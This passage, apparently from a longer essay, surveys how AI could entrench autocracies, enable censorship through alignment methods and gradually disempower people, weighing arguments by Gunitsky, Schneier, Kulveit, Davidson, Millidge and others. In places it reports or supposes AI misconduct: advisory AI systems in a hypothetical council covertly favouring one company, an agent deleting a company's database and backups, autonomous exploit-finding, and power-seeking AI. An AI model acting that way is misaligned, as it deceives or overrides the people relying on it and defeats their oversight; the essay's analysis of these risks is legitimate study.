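The regime's opponents can use AI as well. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but argue that it also helps activists to organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Organising gives people less power, however, if the regime no longer needs them. A general strike works because the country cannot run without the strikers. Forethought argues that AI could replace them, along with the supporters a new regime would otherwise need.

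Obedient AI would help an autocracy least against foreign pressure. It might soften sanctions by doing work that once required foreign experts, but it gives no protection against a stronger army, and if the country depends on imported chips, other countries can withhold those too. An autocracy would be safe from other countries only if it were far ahead of them in AI or if no other countries remained.

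### Loyalty, competence and two ways to get both

Dictators need censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and administrators, but cannot fully trust any of them. The most able are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars and is popular with the troops is also well placed to stage a coup. Rulers have therefore tended to prefer loyal people to talented ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that they chose "crackpots and fools", whose mediocrity was the best guarantee of their loyalty. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. The trade-off helps the regime's opponents, because a state full of loyal mediocrities makes bad decisions and copes poorly with a crisis.

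The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think that AI might let autocrats escape the trade-off in two ways. A ruler can use AI to monitor subordinates so closely that they dare not shirk or conspire, or can replace them with AI. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, describes both ways, and *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises them. In academic work Gunitsky calls both "agency alignment", since an official with private interests is to a ruler roughly what a misaligned AI system is to its developer.

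One example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system for catching corrupt officials. It cross-referenced more than 150 government databases and could detect signs of corruption, such as a change in an official's spending, without relying on informants, who have their own interests. Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials even though only 30 counties and cities were using it. In 2019, local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

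The rollback shows that officials can defeat monitoring if the government still needs their cooperation. But it did not last. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for new tools against corruption, and the party's top disciplinary body stressed the use of big data. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case from that month in Zhejiang province. AI flagged suspicious tenders in several public projects, and investigators detained Feng Jiang, a state assets administrator who had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. A local anti-corruption official said there were too many tenders for people to check them all. In both cases the AI was used to detect theft, which leaves traces in financial records, whereas an official who privately hopes the regime will fall may leave no trace until it is too late.

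Monitoring would also catch officials the public might want to protect. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) calls bureaucrats who slow-walk orders, leak documents and refuse to cooperate "democracy's quiet sentinels". Nagawa expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies create new legal protections.

Replacing subordinates with AI goes further, because it removes the people who could betray the ruler. Two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said that a growing number of its anchors were computer-generated, and later added that such anchors need no salary and "won't get arrested". The example is limited, because Ovsyannikova was an editor rather than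 an anchor, and a newsroom with computer-generated anchors still has editors.

Governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the official target as converting half of all "operations, services, and tasks" to models driven by AI agents. Huda Al Hashimi, an official speaking for the project, described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". By late November the cabinet had approved a strategy, and 17 partners had joined FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to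 Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the partners.

The Emirati plan is good evidence that an autocracy wants to automate its administration on a large scale, but so far it is little evidence of whether this makes a ruler safer. The government could meet its announced target of automating half its tasks by choosing only those in which nobody would think of disobeying, such as renewing licences. The trade-off disappears only when AI takes over work in which a human might have refused or plotted.

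### Whether such a regime could last for good

The fear of permanent dictatorship is older than the current generation of AI. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about it in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), an essay for a volume on global catastrophic risks. In a summary on the blog Econlib (2005), he first took some comfort from how short-lived the major totalitarian regimes had been. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping allowed people to return to relatively normal lives after Mao Zedong died.

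Caplan nevertheless thought that a lasting totalitarian order was more likely than most people supposed. In an extract from the essay on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He also warned that people who want a world government to deal with other global risks could make this greater risk more likely.

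Caplan acknowledged that his estimate is a considered guess. It assumes that someone could unite the world under one regime, which would remove foreign pressure, and that the regime could survive many changes of leader without softening the way the Soviet Union and China did. His own examples make the second condition look hard to meet.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of almost any values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They examine the things that have brought institutions down, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion and social changes that favour new values, and ask whether an institution staffed by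 AGI would still be vulnerable to them.

Preserving the goals is the easier part, since digital copies can correct one another. Suppose a regime stores three copies of its founding instructions, compares them regularly and lets the majority overrule any copy that differs. If each copy has an independent probability p of an error at a particular point between two checks, the majority will be wrong there with probability

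3p²(1 − p) + p³.

When p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. Five copies reduce it to about one in a hundred million, and more copies reduce it further. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it covers decay and accidents but not a saboteur with access to every copy.

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is perfectly preserved. Somebody has to decide how instructions from one century apply to the problems of another, and human institutions drift because each generation of interpreters has its own views. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that the rest of its thinking never altered, copying the file would be enough to preserve them. AGI may not work that way, so Finnveden and colleagues also consider whether its goals would drift as it learned, how it would interpret the original goals, and how the institution could verify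 that new systems were loyal.

The argument therefore assumes that AGI exists, that its builders can align it with complicated goals, that the institution can check the alignment of every successor, and that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. It concerns what would be possible and gives no probability that anyone would do it. It applies equally to good and bad values. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century might be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called the claim about stability one of the weakest points of the case and described the original treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

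Intent alignment towards the current ruler keeps that ruler in office, but it does not lock in the ruler's policies. AI that obeys whoever is in charge would have obeyed Stalin, and then the successors who reduced the killing. To preserve a founder's policies, AI would have to be aligned with a fixed set of goals and refuse later rulers' orders to change them. Nobody could revise those goals, including the founder and the founder's heirs, and plenty of dictators might prefer to keep the right to change their minds.

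### The engineers whom a ruler cannot check

Gunitsky and Schneier think that a dictator who used automation to escape an unreliable bureaucracy would end up depending on a much smaller group of people who are harder to monitor. AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and this work is too technical for the ruler to judge.

They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that was created to protect Roman emperors but auctioned off the empire in the second century. The engineers decide which information reaches the ruler, in what form, and which threats the system flags. They can also adjust the algorithms that select posts for deletion or people for arrest, all without anyone in the palace noticing.

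Gunitsky and Schneier use the example of the march on Moscow by Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries in 2023. Vladimir Putin relied on the security services to explain what was happening. A future ruler in that position would rely on software that sorts intercepted messages, filters camera feeds and turns regional reports into dashboards. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could help without fighting, by letting the alerts arrive a few hours late. Gunitsky and Schneier compare this to the fall of Nero, whom the Praetorian Guard replaced simply by abandoning him for a rival.

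Regimes seem to know how much they need technical specialists. When IT workers began to leave Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it began mobilisation seven months later, it gave them full waivers. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. But the Kremlin also had ordinary economic and military reasons to stop a brain drain. Its concessions show that engineers were scarce and valuable, and don't show that they could decide who rules.

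The *Foreign Affairs* essay assumes that the praetorians come from the regime's own population. Gunitsky later added that in most autocracies they will be foreigners, because few countries can build the most advanced AI. For example, OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies subject to American law, will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. The US government can cut off access, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

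Rulers have long used foreign guards to protect themselves against coups, because foreign soldiers have no local following to help them seize power. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company owned by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign engineers also lack a local following, but relying on them makes the ruler dependent on another government, which hiring mercenaries does not.

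An obvious reply is that AI now does much of the engineering itself. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous, but Gunitsky does not expect this in the foreseeable future. Some of Schneier's other writing supports the reply. In April 2026, he and Barath Raghavan wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could find flaws in operating systems and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance, including flaws that thousands of developers had missed. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's system carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Software that can do this can also do much of the maintenance that a surveillance network needs.

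The same paper describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An autocrat would want engineers on hand to deal with such accidents. But solving alignment would prevent them, so an autocrat would have less need for engineers in the scenario where people worry about permanent dictatorship.

The reply does not show that the ruler could do without trusted experts. Cutting a team from a thousand engineers to ten strengthens the objection, since ten people can conspire more easily than a thousand. Only removing the last few engineers would answer it, and that requires a way to verify that the AI is loyal. A ruler who cannot read the code might use one AI system to check another, but would need a reason to trust the first, and that reason would have to come from whoever built it. Kastner's fictional chief executive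 is in the same position. A cautious ruler could buy systems from several rival teams and have them audit one another, so that a plot would need people in every team. This would reduce the danger but give more outsiders access to the ruler's systems.

Present governments are not close to doing without human engineers. The Emirates' plan to automate half of federal operations has so far brought 17 outside partners into the government's systems. In China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than the party, build the leading models. Gunitsky and Schneier's objection may weaken quickly, because the evidence supports the claim that AI can replace a large share of engineering work. But the evidence does not yet show that a ruler could safely dismiss the remaining engineers.

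### How censors already use alignment methods

Autocracies can benefit from progress in alignment even before they have robots or automated ministries. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb work equally well to stop it from sharing historical facts and political opinions. Whoever defines "harmful" output determines what the methods do. They distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which distorts it. They acknowledge that societies draw the limits of free speech differently, and reserve "misuse" for uses that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no say.

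They compare the three stages at which developers control a language model:

| Stage | How a censor could use it | What it requires | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remove facts or viewpoints before the model learns them | The whole training process, great computing power and high expertise | Fundamental |
| Further training on preferences or written guidelines | Reward approved opinions and refusals | The model's weights, with moderate to high computing power and expertise | Persistent, though others can undo it |
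| Controls while the model is running | Add hidden instructions, or block answers with a classifier | Access to the running system and little expertise | Superficial |

Ball and Hackemann document China's use of the first two. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Companies filter problematic keywords out of their training data, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. The internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot accordingly decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

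Chinese censorship also affects Western models. Their answers are censored to some degree when users write in simplified Chinese, because the text available for training in that language has already passed through the state's controls. Ball and Hackemann also cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have tried to shape models, and that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity. Private owners can shape models too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok, and its tone then quickly changed.

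This is stronger evidence than the scenarios about robot armies, because it concerns what regimes already do with existing techniques. But it only concerns control of information, and a chatbot that refuses to mention Tiananmen does not stop a general from plotting. The control is also incomplete. Users can get around refusals with known tricks, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train many of the refusals away.

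A regime also has to make people use the models it has shaped. On 2 December 2026, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state needed to quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. He estimated that most AI users in Russia depend on models built abroad. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that Russia has passed a law making the country's "spiritual and moral values" part of its AI regulation, and that Moscow is restricting access to foreign models while promoting Russian ones.

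## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over society even if nobody wanted them to. Companies, governments and individuals would replace human workers, officials and even friends with AI, one decision at a time, because the AI was cheaper, faster or more patient. Each choice could make sense to the person making it, but together the choices could leave humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The researchers call this an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

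Their argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, so they cannot neglect them completely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than deliberate steering does, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The residual-risk argument made a similar claim about rulers, who have always needed other people's cooperation, but their claim also covers markets and cultures, which have no ruler.

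### The economy

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. In an economy like this, people mostly make things for other people. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas will work for money, and because they have earned money themselves by doing other useful work. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI.

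Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines could not do. But AI could learn the new jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures that would speed up the replacement of human workers. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff but not for software. Young people who expect AI to take over an occupation may not train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

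Rising pay would not mean that workers were safe. In a simplified model based on earlier economic simulations, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might live better than they do now, on dividends or state payments, while a growing share of the economy went to activities that did nothing for them. In the absolute case, they could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment requires the extra assumption that someone, or some AI system, has the money to outbid people and a reason to spend it on things that people don't want.

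### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs, art and media, and treat ideas as competitors that survive by spreading. Until now, every idea has needed human followers. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which set a very loose limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated, a belief could spread even if its human followers did badly or it had none.

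The researchers' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data that companies used to train later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, started behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They say the harm was small. The example shows that AI models can pass on a cultural pattern, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

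People might welcome a culture run largely by AI. AI companions, for example, can offer unlimited patience, which few human friends have. Human art might also flourish while mattering less. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but remain marginal within the states around them.

### The state

A government needs taxes, officials and soldiers, and has usually had to give people something in return. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more inclusive. States built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get motivated armies. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

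AI could weaken this bargain even if no leader planned to exploit it. Automated police and soldiers would obey orders that people might refuse. AI systems could draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them. Tax revenue would no longer depend on whether people had work.

Suppose a country's national income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is profits. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then triples the economy, but wages fall to 5 per cent of income. The tax rates are invented, and the example ignores sales taxes.

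| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 57 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

Workers used to take home 42 after tax and now take home 10.5. The government can pay them the missing 31.5, so nobody is poorer, and still have 30 left for everything else, more than its entire former budget. But three quarters of these households' income now comes from the government, and the government hardly needs them. A month-long general strike would once have cost it 1.5 in wage taxes, or 6 per cent of its annual revenue, as well as tax on the profits of every business that had to close. It would now lose about 0.4 in wage taxes, or 0.6 per cent. Better schools that raised wages by a tenth would once have increased revenue by 7 per cent, and would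 now increase it by 0.7 per cent.

Everyone in this example can still vote, and voters can insist on good schools even if the schools don't pay for themselves. But they have lost the economic leverage that used to support their votes. How much this matters depends on how well democracy works without that leverage, so researchers study countries that already get their income from something other than their citizens' work.

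### What oil-funded states show

Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil a rentier state. Its government doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits to behave similarly. Other writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil producers. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which became part of an essay series with that name, argues that AI that replaces labour will reduce society's incentives to care about people.

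Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. Rose Hadshar, who worked on Forethought's report on coups, gave rough estimates of oil's share of government revenue in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. She put it at about 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the money as its own.

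Hadshar offered two explanations. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, and these may have protected it. If so, today's democracies have reason for hope. Or Norway may have escaped because oil provides less than a third of its revenue. That would be worrying, because Hadshar expects nearly all government revenue to come from AI eventually.

These figures are consistent with both explanations, because Norway has both the older democracy and the smaller share of oil revenue. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a country that was already a firm democracy when oil began to provide nearly all its revenue. Bad government may also make a country more dependent on oil, because badly governed countries often fail to develop other industries.

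The Gulf states also complicate the claim that people gain influence by being needed. Migrants do much of the work there but have very few rights. Their employers need workers but can replace any particular worker who complains. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can collectively refuse to cooperate, and laws on unions and residence affect that as much as technology does.

The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger in one way. Oil money can pay soldiers and police officers but cannot replace them, so even the richest oil state depends on people who might refuse an order, while a state with capable enough AI would not. But the comparison may also overstate the danger, because a government can own an oil field outright, whereas many citizens could own shares in AI companies and have an independent income. Oil states therefore give some reason to expect trouble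 when governments stop needing taxpayers, but they are not proof that an established democracy would fail.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can work against people as easily as for them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so one institution might protect people when another fails them. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. If AI gives companies more money and a cheaper way to persuade, they can use both to win laws that let them automate further, and then earn more.

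Trying to fix one kind of loss can make another more likely. In the tax example, the government replaced people's lost wages but gained economic power over them. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help them resist it, but would also make the government more susceptible to any beliefs voters had picked up from AI-generated culture.

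In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who led Forethought's work on coups, asked why the economy, culture and the state, which now serve people fairly well, wouldn't help keep one another that way. A connection between two institutions does not determine which one will influence the other, so the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI weakening people's position in all three at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to adopt AI, and because a country that held back could fall behind. They propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and building faster democratic procedures, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

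### A few people in charge, or nobody

This process could end with a small elite keeping control while everyone else loses it, or with the elite losing control too. Writers often use "gradual disempowerment" for both outcomes, although only the second would disempower humanity as a whole.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes how a small elite could come to rule through power grabs or through wealth. Wealth could make some people so influential that existing institutions no longer restrained them, and the public might be too confused or misinformed to object. In the article's scenario, the US government brings all advanced AI projects under a council of officials and company executives in 2029. A fictional company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue.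 When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that this would lead to collapse and victory for China, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035, the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

This story has no coup, but it does involve some scheming, because the council's AI systems subtly favour Apex. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes a version without scheming, in which elites let markets and competition run their course and everyone else loses influence as a result. That version doesn't quite fit Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which requires an actor who uses power to disempower the majority.

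Elections would probably survive. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagined American parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems from technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters would be content because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

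Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that pensioners and unemployed people already vote, so democracies must give people a say for reasons other than their usefulness. Hadshar agreed but did not think those reasons were secure, because most of the world's population does not live in a democracy and AI-generated content could change people's values quickly. She also did not want everyone's rights to depend on the goodwill of whoever ended up in charge. The comparison with pensioners is also limited, because the state still needs millions of workers who expect to retire one day.

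Intent alignment does nothing to prevent rule by an elite, and probably makes it easier. A company's owners can dismiss their human staff more safely if the AI does what the owners want. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether alignment would prevent the other outcome, in which nobody is in charge. One reason to expect that it would is that an AI system that obeys its controller leaves the controller in charge.

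### Whether aligned AI would keep anyone in control

Davidson agrees that governments may lose interest in people whose work has no value, and that power could gather in the hands of business owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that those few people would lose power too if alignment were solved. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite technical alignment are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess does not cover a gradual process that leaves a few people in charge, or one that happens because AI is misaligned. Davidson calls the post rough notes from a couple of days' work, and he does not calculate the figure.

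His main reason is that a few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies. They would have strong selfish reasons not to give up control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He also expects honest AI advisers to warn them in time.

Kulveit replied in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this misunderstands who controls large institutions. The person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than they control it. For example, the British state does much in the king's name that he does not decide. Its tax authority, still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, grew out of bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. Today the king has almost no say in what is collected or how it is spent.

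Kulveit therefore asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, it could do the state's work while officials merely approved its decisions. A company's AI might similarly put the company's interests above those of anyone in it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system correctly pursues its given goals. Großmann makes a similar argument that individually aligned systems can be harmful in combination.

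Davidson responded by asking why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's case is strongest in a constitutional democracy, where the legal safeguards against personal dictatorship also make it hard for any one official to take back control from an automated administration. A legislature could still change the AI's goals by passing a law. To show that it would not, Kulveit would have to explain why elected politicians would keep approving decisions that were slowly making them irrelevant.

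The king is also an imperfect example. Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II deposed after they defied Parliament, and that later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some peaceful surrenders than a quiet drift, and the power passed from one group of people to another.

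One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested a different way for elites to lose control. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system do as it liked with the leader's domain afterwards. Rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up, even if they cared more about the distant future. Davidson thought this scenario required misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand over to a system that represented human interests. The co-author disagreed, because leaders face hard trade-offs and may put selfish, short-term goals first. The co-author also worried that people might knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it, even if they knew how to build AI that did not seek power. This is compatible with intent alignment, because the AI would be doing what its controller had asked. But the scenario requires many powerful people to make the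 same reckless choice, and neither side offered evidence about how often they would.

People can delegate decisions to AI without losing influence, provided they can take the decisions back. Someone who hires a lawyer, for example, gives up many decisions but can still dismiss the lawyer. Davidson argues that refusing to delegate to well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that even a loss of human control is much less troubling if it happens peacefully and AI agents deserve to inherit the future as human children do.

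### Whether shares and taxes would preserve influence

Davidson responds to the economic part of the argument by arguing that people will own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, copies are so easy to make that competition between them may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. People who know nothing about investing could have AI manage their money. On this view, wealth would become very concentrated but would still belong to humans.

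Beren Millidge had argued against this kind of optimism in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. Although they seemed perfectly placed to dominate industry, which needed huge investments, they became minor players or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

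Millidge explains that the aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital. Farmland had predictable yields, so landlords could charge tenants almost everything they produced beyond what they needed to live. Factories were far more profitable, but landowners knew too little about them to judge how much rent a factory owner could afford. Much of the new wealth went to people who had started with one mine or mill and reinvested the profits. Buying a share of everything would have protected the aristocrats, but this is difficult even now, because an index fund holds established companies and much of the growth during an economic revolution comes from new ones.

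Small losses add up. Suppose that in each round of growth the existing owners fail to capture a fraction *l* of the new wealth, and that each round lasts long enough for new wealth to dwarf the old. After *n* rounds their share of the economy is roughly

(1 − *l*)ⁿ.

If people lose 1 per cent of their share of wealth in each round, their share halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose half, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens today, their share falls below 1 per cent in seven. They could still grow richer. If the economy tripled each round while their share halved, their wealth would grow by 50 per cent each round. Millidge therefore expects people to live better for a long time even as they lose economic power.

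The wealth that aristocrats failed to capture in the Industrial Revolution went to other people. Wealth would pass from people to AI systems only if those systems could own property and keep what they earned. Davidson sees no reason for competition to lead to this, because an owner can let an AI system trade unsupervised and still keep the profits. Millidge partly agrees, arguing in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents and recommending that agents be kept strictly aligned to human instructions. If alignment were solved and everyone used it to keep agents following human instructions, AI systems would accumulate no wealth of their own.

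Some people would then overtake others in the ways Millidge's other points describe. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. It concludes that with full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital might be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Even equal access to good investments would not reduce inequality. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everybody had equally good AI advisers, everybody's savings would grow at the same rate, so the poor would have no way to catch up with the rich.

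Owning shares also gives people less control than it seems. Millidge points out that shareholders, especially those with small stakes in many companies, rarely know enough to direct the managers. They would know even less if AI ran those companies at great speed. An aligned AI might follow the managers' wishes or the company's stated goals, and a pensioner with a few shares would have little influence over either.

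Kulveit objected that both shares and taxes depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and pay out the money. Davidson asked how this would differ from today, when property already depends on the state. Another participant answered that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

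Davidson proposed a way to reduce this dependence. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not rely on each year's budget. This would be safer than the annual payments in the tax example, because a government would have to confiscate property to take the money away instead of cutting a benefit. But citizens would still need courts or some other power able to stop the confiscation.

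### Whether people would resist

People may resist losing influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out organised resistance. The only feedback between parts of society that either account describes is the kind that makes matters worse. For example, automation makes companies richer, and they use the money to win permission for more automation. Jedlička argues that automation would also create opponents, who could slow, stop or redirect it.

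Jedlička thinks these accounts come close to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Their decisions depend on what they believe will happen. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could do so.

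The criticism slightly overstates a real weakness. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures on each institution spill over into the others, so people could not rely on governments or public opinion to hold companies back. They also propose laws and cultural norms to limit AI's influence, though they expect these to work mostly as stopgaps. Jedlička thinks resistance would grow as the losses grow, but Kulveit and colleagues don't treat it that way.

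The rollback of China's Zero Trust system suggests that people can successfully resist a state that needs their cooperation, though the Communist Party later returned to similar methods. Strikes and refusals would become less effective as AI took over people's work, so resistance would have to succeed while that work was still needed.

Davidson argues for doing less about the problem now because it would develop slowly. A coup might be over before anyone could respond, whereas people could watch a gradual loss of influence develop, understand it better and use AI to help fix it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would weaken people's ability to correct it, because voters, unions and officials would have less power by the time the harm was obvious.

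Resistance might not make the transition safer. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect powerful AI soon. He thinks the worst disruption could come from conflicts over AI as well as from AI itself. If he is right, people are less likely to lose power smoothly than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, and more likely to fight violently over AI.

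## The case for counting these dangers as catastrophic AI risks

A danger that survives the solution of alignment is not automatically catastrophic, and it need not be an AI risk in any useful sense. Anyone who wants AI-enabled coups, lasting autocracies and gradual disempowerment on the list of catastrophic AI risks has to defend four further premises:

1. The harm would be vast.
2. It would be permanent, or close to it.
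3. AI is what makes it possible.
4. The people who build or govern AI can reduce it.

Sienicki and Sienicki include concentration of power among the ways AI could bring about a civilisational catastrophe, even if the technology does exactly what its operators intend. But they hold that concentration alone is not enough to establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone arguing for either outcome must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. They also do not assume that spreading AI widely would be safe, because it might then be harder to monitor what people do with it.

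By this standard, a company owning 90% of the world's AI chips would only be a reason for concern, and fifty years of dictatorship would not be proof that it was permanent.

### How bad rule by a few would be

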